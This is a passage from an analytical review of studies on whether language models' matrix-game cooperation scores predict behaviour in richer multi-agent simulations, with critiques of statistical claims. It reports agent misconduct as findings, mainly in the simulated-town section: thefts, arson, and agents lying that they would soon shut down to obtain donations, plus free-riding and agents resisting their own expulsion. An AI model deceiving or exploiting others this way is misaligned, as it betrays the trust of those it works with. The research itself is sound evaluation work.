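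Borah also tested skills separately, with very different results. All six models in the table were nearly perfect at calculating the next round's pool, and they chose a sustainable plan over an immediate grab in 92% to 96% of questions. GPT-4o-mini gave a sustainable answer every time when asked how much to take, yet its groups collapsed in the first round under a king. Since nearly every model now passes the arithmetic tests, those tests can no longer explain why some groups survive and others don't. Across all 11 models, the share the dominant agent took predicted collapse much better. The larger it was, the sooner the pool collapsed (correlation −0.86).

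Even a completely selfish king should preserve the pool until near the end. If the other three agents take $15 each, a king who takes the remaining $75 in the first round earns 25 and then nothing. A king who takes $15 in every round earns 240, provided that the others do the same. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left, which was bad for everyone, including themselves. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calls this kind of overuse in a simulated energy supply "self-defeating" and treats it as a failure of coordination.

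### Rules the agents write themselves

People who manage real fisheries and forests often make rules to restrain one another. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) added elected leaders to a simulated commons. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents write binding laws for the GovSim fishery. After each harvest, agents could propose short programs that capped catches, imposed fines, moved savings between agents or expelled a member. The software tested each proposal and showed voters a preview of its effects. Proposals that won a majority stayed in force in later rounds.

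Rehm also required each of the five agents to have 7 tons per round, or 35 tons in total. An agent had to drop out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. In the abundant version, a full lake could supply 50 tons per round. In the second version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 32.5 tons, and in the third it shrank to supply only 28, enough for four agents but not five. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times in each setting.

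The main measure was whether the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Rehm calls this "intact" survival, but groups that expelled members by law also count.

| Setting | Intact survival without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking, barely enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking, not enough for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, intact survival was 22.5 percentage points higher with laws than without. This difference could be due to chance, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Five of the eight models improved with laws, and Mistral Small 4 got worse. Under fatal scarcity, laws made no significant difference. A cooperation score from the abundant lake would not have helped predict outcomes in the shrinking one, where almost every group failed with or without laws.

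The agents proposed laws that could have saved the group. Across the three settings, 16.9% of all proposals would have expelled a member named in the preview, but voters passed only 1.6% of these. Most agents were also less willing to support their own bill once the preview showed that it would expel them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bills 85% of the time when they would expel another member, but only 3% of the time when they would expel Qwen.

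Votes also depended on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm had agents vote on different versions of a law from one of the runs. When the law would expel someone immediately, so that the preview named the victim, 8% voted yes, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the preview showed no effects. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, even though most of them described the removal correctly in their own words. In a separate experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt moved support for the voter's own removal from as low as 2.5% to as high as 91%.

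Under fatal scarcity, two changes each raised intact survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. One let the agents reason at length before proposing laws and making decisions. The other gave the group a treasury of 100 tons, which it could distribute only by passing a law. All 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning did so by reducing their membership, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members. An operator who saw only the survival rates would miss this difference.

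## Talk, contracts and open action spaces

Rehm's agents could both fish and pass laws. Other researchers have given agents mediators, contracts, messages or a town to run. Each addition takes the agents further from a matrix game's choice between two letters. These experiments are easiest to interpret when they keep a familiar game and add one option at a time.

### Four additions to a one-shot dilemma

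*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first tested models on four one-shot games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game in which both players choose at the same time. Each model was told to maximize its own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time, though only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

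They then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another with the same players, who saw the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw how each new partner had treated others. In a fuller version, they also saw how those other players had behaved in earlier rounds. The remaining two mechanisms, mediators and contracts, can make cooperation in a player's interest even in a single round.

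A mediator is a third party that can choose a move on a player's behalf, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In this study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

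A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. A lone defector then gets 1 point and a lone cooperator gets 2, and the payments cancel out if both defect. So cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them before playing.

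Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, though universal defection remains an equilibrium. In practice, the mechanisms differed greatly. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

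| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

GPT-4o cooperated the most in one-shot games but earned the least of all the models under repetition, mediators and contracts. With a mediator, it achieved 24% of the possible gain, compared with at least 85% for Claude and both versions of Gemini. GPT-4o often failed to delegate, and in some cases it identified the best move but chose at random to stay unpredictable. Its cooperation in the one-shot games may also have come from choosing at random.

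The other models had almost the same one-shot scores, but with a mediator they achieved between 58% and 87% of the gain, a spread those scores could not have predicted. But higher earnings don't always mean more cooperation. Claude earned less than GPT-5.2 with contracts partly because it was sometimes too generous.

Reputation worked worst, in ways the theory doesn't explain. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Cooperation also rose when another round became less likely, although a player then has less reason to protect its reputation. The fuller record did worse than the simple one, but the effect went the other way in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, where Claude improved more when donors saw more history.

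### Messages and practice games

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" because, unlike a contract, it doesn't bind anyone. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested it in a four-player stag hunt by letting each agent send one word before choosing. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3%. In groups with two pairs of models, each pair from one family, average payoffs rose from 17.9 to 30.0 because the agents stopped making coordination errors. The cooperation rate in those groups didn't reflect this improvement, since it hardly changed, going from 52.2% to 50.0%.

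Talking can also raise cooperation while lowering everyone's payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou tested the effect of talking in a ten-round public goods game in which four players could pay to punish one another.

| Growth of the pot | Contribution rate without messages | With messages | Average payoff without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| 4 times | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

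They attribute the loss in the first row to the exploitation and punishment of agents that signaled a willingness to cooperate. The second row is not a social dilemma, because each contributed token grows fourfold and four players share it equally. The player who gave it gets the whole token back, so nobody gains by holding out. Messages only had to help the group agree on a plan that required no sacrifice. Discussion also reduced overharvesting in GovSim. Still, these results show why a forecaster needs to know what happens to welfare as well as to the cooperation rate.

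In a separate experiment, Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether practice on simpler games would prepare agents for the public goods game with punishment. The agents played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player version, then a short public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the agents' next prompts. Agents that went through the full sequence earned 27.4% less in the final game than agents that had not practiced. This figure is not comparable with the 48.3% from the stag hunt, which measures cooperation in a different game.

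The strategic lessons, rather than the practice games themselves, caused the drop in earnings. Agents that played the same sequence but received bland advice instead, such as to consider the options carefully, earned 251.1 tokens. Those given the strategic lessons earned 153.6, over a quarter less than the 211.7 earned by agents without practice. The lessons had summarized short games in which defection was profitable, and many agents used these source games to predict, wrongly, that defection would also be profitable in the longer target game. One DeepSeek agent cited the earlier prisoner's dilemma as its reason for defecting from the first round.

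### Cooperation over many steps

In these games, cooperation is still a single move that the researcher has defined in advance. In a sequential social dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects through what it does over many steps. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues developed the idea in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), using agents that learned by trial and error and used no language. In their game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. A wolf cooperates by following a policy (a rule for choosing its next move in each situation) that keeps it near its partner as they close in on the prey.

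Researchers can still estimate a payoff table for such a game, but they first need examples of cooperative and uncooperative policies. Leibo and colleagues trained wolves in two versions of the game, one with a large reward distance and group bonus and one where both were small. They labeled the policies from the first version cooperative and those from the second uncooperative. They then had the policies play each other in every combination and averaged the scores. The average score is R for two cooperative wolves and P for two uncooperative ones. In a mixed pair, the cooperative wolf's average is S and the uncooperative wolf's is T.

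The order of the four averages shows which matrix game the situation resembles. In an invented example, two cooperative wolves average 6 points each and two uncooperative ones average 3, while in a mixed pair the cooperative wolf averages 1 and its partner 4. This is a stag hunt, because a wolf with a cooperative partner does best by cooperating. If the uncooperative wolf in the mixed pair averaged 7 instead of 4, it would be a prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues found both games in Wolfpack, depending on its settings, as well as chicken, in which a player does better by cooperating if the other defects.

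A model's prisoner's dilemma score may therefore come from the wrong matrix game for predicting its behavior in a richer setting. Researchers could check this by first estimating the richer setting's payoff table, but that table would describe only the policies they selected. More skillful agents or a different definition of cooperation could produce a different table.

Skill itself affects how much agents cooperate. DeepMind's summary of this work, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, reports that agents able to carry out more complex strategies cooperated less in Gathering, an apple-collecting game, but more in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes close coordination. The second effect can't appear in a prisoner's dilemma, which takes no such skill.

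### Language models in the orchard

Early attempts to put language models in such environments exposed another problem with the word "cooperative". In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) used an orchard from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of environments for testing groups of agents. Apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so taking the last one kills the tree. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for five steps. Three agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played together, with ten runs per condition.

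Agents prompted to be cooperative earned the least, those prompted to be selfish earned more, and those given neither instruction earned the most. The cooperative agents rarely used the beam, even though it was the only way to stop another agent from stripping the trees. The instructions hardly changed how often agents went for a tree's last apple. When the researchers told all three agents that one of them, named Pedro, was selfish, the other two aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro.

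In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a defector only by defecting, so punishing lowers the player's own cooperation rate. In the orchard, punishing and defecting are separate actions, and refusing to punish can harm the group. A high cooperation rate that comes from never retaliating could therefore predict poor outcomes when players share a resource.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had a poor grasp of how the orchard worked, so these results are weak evidence about current models. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight much newer models. In each run, five agents, usually copies of the same model, played five trials of up to 400 steps on one map. Every model played on three maps. The agents could not talk, but they could keep notes between trials. They had to discover some rules themselves, such as how many points an apple of each color and ripeness was worth.

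The two environments are OpenHarvest, another orchard, and OpenCleanup, where apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Agents score by eating apples, so an agent that cleans the river benefits everyone but loses time it could spend eating.

Guo and colleagues estimated the payoffs by having GPT-6 Luna play all five agents, varying how many were told to care about the whole group and how many only about their own score. In the orchard, an agent always earned more by being selfish, whatever its partners did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The river game is closer to chicken, because an agent did better by being selfish if the other four cooperated, but better by cooperating if the other four were selfish, since nobody eats unless someone cleans.

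Most teams divided the cleaning less evenly as the trials went on. Guo and colleagues measured this by the "effective number of cleaners", 1/Σs², where s is each agent's share of the cleaning. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 1/(0.36 + 0.04), or 2.5. The number fell for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which seems to have been slow to learn how to clean.

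A fall in the number of agents who clean can reflect either free-riding or a sensible division of labor. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept cleaning nearly as much in total and maintained their earnings, which suggests that they specialized. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cleaned less in total and earned less. Some agents on these teams wrote in their notes that they would leave the cleaning to others. A cooperation rate based only on how many agents cleaned would not have shown this difference.

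In the orchard, every team ran out of apples before the end of the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 13.5 points per agent, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 10.2. Claude earned 0.84 points per apple and GPT-6 Sol 0.73, so a Claude agent ate about 16 apples and a GPT-6 Sol agent about 14. Roughly half of Claude's advantage therefore came from skill in picking apples when they were worth more, rather than from restraint.

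Claude's agents also became less restrained over time. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones, as the agents decided that the others would take any apples they left. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The prompt didn't tell the agents that their rivals were copies of the same model.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one group. In the river game, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the orchard, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the trees died as quickly as they did for the other models' teams.

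The same model with the same partners therefore kept cooperating in one environment and stopped in the other, so no single cooperation score could have predicted both results. Both fit the estimated payoffs, since cleaning a river can still benefit a player when nobody else cleans it, while sparing apples that others will eat does not. A forecaster who knew the payoffs and expected Claude to follow them would have predicted the direction of both results, although the payoff estimates come from GPT-6 Luna and only three maps.

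### Unfamiliar social situations

Grid worlds still give agents a short list of moves. In Concordia, a simulation framework, agents describe in words what they want to do, and a software game master decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that used Concordia to test agents whose interests partly overlapped and partly conflicted. In its scenarios, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played small matrix games after discussing them.

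The 25 teams could practice on public scenarios, but the organizers ranked them on new ones, which changed the time, place and number of players and introduced unfamiliar partners. The agent's own type was in the majority in some of these scenarios, while in others the agent was a newcomer that had to adapt to how everyone else behaved.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than the organizers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Persuasion distinguished the best agents from the baseline more than any other skill did, and a standard matrix game gives a player no chance to persuade anyone.

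Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation. If so, good results did not carry over even between variations on the same five situations, a much smaller change than from a payoff table to a negotiation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these teams had fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios.

All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024 that sometimes failed to produce sensible answers, so the scores don't show how current models would do. But because the model was the same for every team, the differences between entries came from the surrounding code, which most matrix-game studies leave out.

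### Three models in games and in simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more freedom. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, live news and weather, and a town hall where they could pass laws. They could also steal, punch each other and burn down buildings, although their instructions described these acts as crimes. Agents lost energy over time and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which they could earn by presenting their achievements and winning their peers' votes.

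The researchers created one town for each of four models and a fifth town with a mix of models. Three of the models were also tested in Affonso's battery of games, which allows a rough comparison that neither paper makes. In those games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first, Gemini 3 Flash second and GPT-5 Mini third.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | Does the games' ranking hold? |
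|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate in the games | 70.9% | 56.8% | 6.3% | – |
| Agents alive after 15 days | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Yes, apart from a tie |
| New articles in the town's constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | Yes |
| Crimes as a share of actions | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.4% | No, Gemini and GPT change places |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 0 | No, the order is reversed |

The games arguably singled out GPT-5 Mini correctly when the outcome is survival. For crime, they suggested that GPT-5 Mini's town would be the most dangerous, but Gemini's was. They ranked the models backwards on honesty.

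Even the agreement on survival may have little to do with cooperation. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the town, and GPT-5 Mini's agents never voted on a proposal, so all ten must have run out of energy. At least three of them used only 21% of the standard noncriminal tools, compared with 73% in Claude's town and 77% in Gemini's. The agents may have refused to help each other, but they may also have failed to work out how to earn credits and recharge. Inactivity would also explain the low crime rate. In the games, GPT-5 Mini only had to name an option, so failing to explore could not have lowered its score.

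Crime is also an imperfect counterpart to defection. The town's rules forbade theft and violence, whereas nothing in a neutrally worded prisoner's dilemma forbids defection. Claude's lack of crimes might therefore reflect obedience to explicit rules more than concern for others. The confirmed deceptions are consistent with this. In nearly all of them, an agent asked for donations, saying that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when it still had credits to spend. This was free-riding on other agents' generosity, but it didn't require any of the tools marked as criminal.

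The counts of deception are rough. A lie told to five agents counted as five lies. Claude's agents survived all 15 days, while GPT-5 Mini's stopped acting partway through. The researchers also left out 11 cases in which Claude's agents spread false claims as part of declared experiments. An AI classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged possible lies, which the researchers then checked against the town's records. The classifier may have missed more lies in the town that also ran on a Gemini model.

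The mixed town shows how much the other residents matter. Crimes made up 4.6% of the actions of Grok 4.1 Fast's agents in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. The rate for Gemini's agents fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while the rates for Claude and GPT-5 Mini rose slightly. After a Gemini agent twice burned down its home, one Claude agent made one threat and committed two thefts, its only violations in 4,122 actions. In Affonso's games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to about 96% of defections by defecting. It retaliated in both settings, but far less often in the town, where an agent could also complain, move away or propose a law.

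This comparison covers only three models, and Akkil and colleagues published figures for only one run of each town. They ran each town several times and say the general pattern held while the numbers varied. They also warn against using the results to rank models. With three models, any one outcome has a one in six chance of matching the games' ranking by luck. The paper tracks 11 indicators. If these were unrelated to the games and to each other, and had no ties, the chance that at least one would match the games' ranking would be about 87%. To test whether the games predict life in the towns, researchers would have to choose the outcome before running the towns and include many more models.

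## Direct tests of whether game results predict later behavior

The comparison between Affonso's games and the simulated towns covered only three models, too few to tell a real link from chance. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested for such a link in 41 open-weight models from 12 families. They had each model play six group games, then had teams of agents running on the same model analyze data and write a scientific report. They conclude that play in the games "robustly" predicts the quality of the reports. Their evidence is strongest for a game called O-Ring, but it is unclear what the score in that game measures.

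### Two games in which one player can ruin the result

In each game, ten players in two groups of five pick a number, usually from 0 to 10. Kumar and colleagues ran every game 50 times per model and used the average choice as the model's score.

In the weakest-link game, the number is a level of effort. Each player earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. If all ten choose 10, each earns 10. If one player drops to 3, that player earns 3 and the other nine lose 4 each. A player who drops to 9 while the others choose 10 earns only 9, so nobody gains by slacking alone. The game is therefore a test of trust, like the stag hunt, and not a social dilemma. The models are told in the prompt that everyone does best if all choose 10, and 64% of the results came close to that.

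O-Ring takes its name from the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Each player withdraws between 0 and 10 units from a shared pool of 200 and pays 1 point per unit. The units go into the player's own work, whose quality is the number withdrawn divided by 10. Each group's production is

1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (the five players' qualities multiplied together).

If both groups produce at least 50, every player receives 20 points. Otherwise, nobody receives anything. If a player withdraws nothing, their quality is zero, which reduces their group's production to zero. The table shows what happens if all ten players withdraw the same amount.

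| Units withdrawn by each player | Share of pool left | Production per group | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 75% | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 70% | 54 | 14 |
| 8 | 60% | 197 | 12 |
| 10 | 50% | 500 | 10 |

The best choice is 6. If only one player drops from 6 to 5, the group's production falls to about 46 and everyone loses the reward, so this isn't a social dilemma either. Withdrawing more than 6 is usually only wasteful, but it can hurt the other group. If three players in one group take 10 while everyone else takes 6, the other group's production falls to 49.8, just below the threshold.

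### The other four games and the habit of picking 10

In the common-pool game, ten players take tokens from a pool of 100. The tokens they leave are tripled and shared equally among all ten. A player who takes a token gets 1 instead of the 0.3 they would have received by leaving it, but the other nine lose 2.7 in total. This makes the game a true social dilemma, and only 0.5% of results came close to the best outcome for the group. In a second version, players can also sanction each other by giving up 1 token to take 2 from someone in the same group.

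The collective-risk game works like Huynh and colleagues' shared-risk game, but with ten players, a target of 100 tokens over ten rounds and a 50% risk. In the public goods game, each player decides how many of 10 tokens to keep, how many to give to a pool for their own group and how many to give to a pool for both groups. The score is the amount given to their own group's pool, where each token returns 0.4 to the giver and 2 to the group.

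Some small models, such as Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B, picked numbers close to 10 whatever the number meant. They took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, which is very selfish, and chose efforts of 9.9 to 10 in the weakest-link game, which is fully cooperative. In the collective-risk game they gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round, although 1 from each player would have been enough. Larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B took 4.1 to 5.3 tokens from the common pool and gave 1.0 to 2.1 per round in the collective-risk game. The scores therefore partly measure whether a model understands the game.

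The instructions printed in the paper may have added to the confusion. Some of them mix up figures for eight and ten players, and the public goods prompt describes a group of five as having eight members. A model that took this literally would calculate a return of 0.25 for each token given to its group, instead of 0.4. The paper also gives the fair share in the collective-risk game as 1.25 tokens per round, which is right for eight players but not for ten.

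### Four teams, one budget and one report

In the science task, four teams worked one after another. The first described a dataset, the second built a statistical model of it, the third evaluated that model, and the fourth wrote the report. Each team had two or three agents with different roles. All but the writers could run code, and any team could message another or ask it to redo its work. The datasets concerned animal populations, industrial sensors, medical patients and the location of natural resources. Kumar and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew which findings a correct report should contain.

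All four teams paid for the text they read and wrote from a single budget of $0.50 to $10. The researchers varied the budget, whether agents could see it, team size and the prompt. They sampled 3,473 combinations of model and condition and completed 17,388 runs.

GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports from 0 to 1 on accuracy (whether they found the true patterns), quality (whether the methods were sound and the numbers specific) and completeness (whether all seven expected sections had real content). Most reports were poor, with an average accuracy of 0.255. A second AI judge gave an average accuracy of 0.395. The two judges agreed less on accuracy (a correlation of 0.59) than on completeness (0.83) or quality (0.88). When human experts graded 50 of the reports on a five-point scale, the main judge's grades differed from theirs by 0.7 to 0.8 points on average. Random grading errors mostly cancel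 out over thousands of reports, but a judge that consistently overrated certain models' style could create or hide a link between game results and report scores.

### The two-level statistical model

Kumar and colleagues used a two-level statistical model. The first level treats a language model's average choice in a game as an imperfect measurement of its true tendency, θ. The expected error is the standard deviation across simulations divided by the square root of the number of simulations, so the estimate of θ for a language model with erratic choices moves closer to the average of all the language models.

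The second level predicts the score y of model i's reports under condition k:

y = α + β·θᵢ + γ·xₖ + δ·bᵢ + error.

Here θᵢ contains the model's tendencies in the six games, and xₖ describes the condition, such as the task and the budget. The last group, bᵢ, records the model's size, whether it is a reasoning variant, and its benchmark scores for following instructions, general knowledge and mathematics. Each β is the change in the report score when a game tendency is one standard deviation higher and everything else in the equation stays the same.

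| Game score | What a higher score means | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-Ring withdrawal | Better up to 6, then wasteful | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Weakest-link effort | More cooperative | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective-risk giving | More cooperative up to the fair share | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Public goods giving | More cooperative | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
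| Common-pool taking | Less cooperative | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (n.s.) |
| Common-pool taking, with sanctions | Less cooperative | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

The 95% interval excludes zero for every entry except the one marked "n.s."

### What the coefficients mean

O-Ring is the only game whose score has the same sign for all three outcomes. The effect on completeness is large, at almost a quarter of the scale. Kumar and colleagues confuse two meanings of "withdraw" when they conclude that models that "withdraw from joint processes" write worse reports. In O-Ring, players contribute to the group's work by withdrawing units, and a player who withdraws nothing makes the team fail.

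Elsewhere they interpret high withdrawal as overuse of a shared resource, which fits the rules better, but only for models that withdraw more than 6 units. For models that withdraw less, a negative coefficient would mean that the better team players wrote worse reports. A straight line can't distinguish between these cases because the best choice is in the middle of the range. It is also possible that O-Ring mainly picks out weak models that answer 10 to everything.

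The other five games don't support a general link between cooperation and good reports. Of their 14 coefficients that differ clearly from zero, six suggest that more cooperative choices go with better reports, and eight suggest the opposite. In the public goods game, for example, models that gave more to their group produced less accurate and less complete reports.

The two common-pool games show why the individual coefficients are hard to interpret. The games are almost the same, yet taking one standard deviation more tokens in one predicts a quality score 0.651 higher, while doing so in the other predicts a score 0.520 lower. Effects this large are implausible on a scale from 0 to 1. They make more sense if models that take more in one game usually take more in the other, because the effects then mostly cancel out. A model that took one standard deviation more in both games would be predicted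 to score only 0.131 higher.

Among models that took the same amount without sanctions, those that took more with sanctions scored higher on accuracy and completeness. These models responded less to the threat of punishment, so the result is the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues infer from the contrast between these games, which they see as evidence that models that respond to the threat write more accurate and complete reports. The benchmark controls also produce odd results, with greater general knowledge associated with lower quality and completeness when everything else is held fixed.

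Because their method fits the game tendencies and the report scores together, the researchers also checked whether the scores had influenced the estimates of the tendencies. When they estimated the tendencies first and then held them fixed, the O-Ring coefficients barely changed for accuracy and completeness but shrank to −0.129 for quality. The two common-pool coefficients for quality shrank by 36% and 50%, and weakest-link effort no longer had a clear effect on completeness.

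### Forty-one models are not 3,473 cases

A model's game scores are the same in every condition, so the β coefficients depend entirely on differences between the 41 models. The equation has 11 predictors that vary only from model to model, which leaves little information to separate their effects.

The equation also lacks an error term for each model. If a model writes good reports for a reason that the 11 predictors miss, such as skill at using tools, all of its reports will be better than expected, but the equation treats each one as separate evidence. The full results in the appendix don't list such a term either, although the researchers included one when they analyzed play in the games.

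A standard approximation shows how much this could matter. If each model has m conditions, and a share ρ of the unexplained variation comes from lasting differences between models, the intervals should be wider by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With about 85 conditions per model, even a ρ of 0.1 should make the intervals about three times as wide. All three O-Ring coefficients would still be clearly negative, but none of the three for the weakest-link game would be distinguishable from zero. The evidence that effort in the weakest-link game is associated with accurate reports, which the paper lists among its main contributions, is therefore much weaker than it looks.

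The 41 models amount to fewer than 41 independent cases, because 15 are versions of Qwen and several pairs are the same model with reasoning on and off. Affonso criticizes earlier game studies for testing so few developers that they could not separate a model's behavior from its developer's training choices. A sample of 12 families is better, but still small for 11 predictors. The conditions are also spread unevenly across the models. The two largest Gemma 4 models and the two Qwen3.6 models account for only 43 of the 3,473 conditions, and they are four of the five models with the highest general-knowledge scores.

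Kumar and colleagues call their analysis "predictive association, not causal identification", because more capable models may do better at both the games and the reports. Their benchmark controls address part of this problem, but none of the benchmarks tests whether a model can work through a long task with tools, which is most of what the report teams had to do. That makes it hard to accept their stronger claim that cooperative disposition is "not reducible to general ability".

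The study also doesn't show that game scores can predict results for a model outside the sample. The full equation explains about 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness, but it includes the tasks and benchmarks as well as the games. The paper doesn't report how much worse the equation does without the game scores. A proper test would leave out one model family, fit the equation to the others, and check whether it predicts the missing family's reports better than size and benchmarks alone.

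### Did the report teams face a dilemma?

If a game about cooperation is to predict behavior in another setting, that setting should give agents some reason not to cooperate. Agents in the report teams had little reason not to, because they all worked on one report and none had a private score or could keep unspent money. An agent that used too much of the budget harmed itself as much as anyone else.

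The budget was also rarely tight. By the paper's prices and token counts, a typical run cost about $0.15, less than a third of the smallest budget. Only the two Qwen3.6 models spent more than $0.50 per run on average. Neither the size of the budget nor hiding it from the agents had a clear effect on any of the three outcomes.

The task is therefore closer to a test of teamwork than to a social dilemma. This may be why O-Ring, which also requires every member to do adequate work, has the most consistent link with the results. Having agents compete for credit or keep what they save would better test whether selfish play in a game predicts selfish behavior in richer settings.

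Play in the games didn't significantly predict what agents wrote to their teammates either. Kumar and colleagues counted 109 terms associated with cooperation and 98 associated with self-interest in the team discussions. After correction for multiple tests, no category of terms was significantly linked to how cooperatively the model had played.

### The same prompt in both settings

In both settings, the researchers sometimes added a theory-of-mind prompt, which asks an agent to reason about what the others think and want. This let them check whether a change that increases cooperation in the games also improves the reports, while avoiding the problem of comparing different models.

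In the games, the prompt moved play toward the best outcome for the group by 0.035, on a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is the Nash equilibrium. In the science task, it raised completeness by 0.023 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. In 1,159 matched runs, it did not significantly change how often teams passed files to one another. The game results thus predicted the direction of the effect for one of three outcomes, and the effects on play and completeness were both small.

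Reasoning variants played about as cooperatively as non-reasoning ones in the games, but their reports were slightly less accurate and complete. This comparison is weaker because it is partly between different models.

### Whether the games save time

Kumar and colleagues recommend the games as a quick, inexpensive way to screen models before using them in teams. They say in their introduction that the games are 67 times faster and use 38 times fewer tokens, but the times they report later suggest a smaller difference in speed. Playing all six games once took 1.5 minutes, while one report took 10.4 minutes, about seven times as long.

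A reliable score takes about 20 rounds of all six games, or half an hour. In that time, a company could produce about three reports. It could reuse the game scores for other tasks, but only if they predict performance on those tasks. For a company with one task in mind, three trial reports would probably be more informative.

Forecasting requires fewer assumptions when the test closely resembles the target setting. The short question that best predicted survival in GovSim repeated the wording of the simulation's own harvest prompt. Matrix games bear little resemblance to the richer settings they are used to predict. In an experiment by Cook and colleagues (2026), language models showed stable preferences when dividing money in simple games, but less stable preferences in more complex tasks that unfolded over time.

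### Training a model on one game and testing it on another

Comparing models can't rule out a hidden cause, such as a developer whose training improves both cooperation and report writing. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one model to play a game differently and checking whether its behavior elsewhere also changes. If it does, the game and the other setting must have something in common. But the training itself may create the connection, so this wouldn't prove that the game score of a model without that training predicts its behavior elsewhere well.

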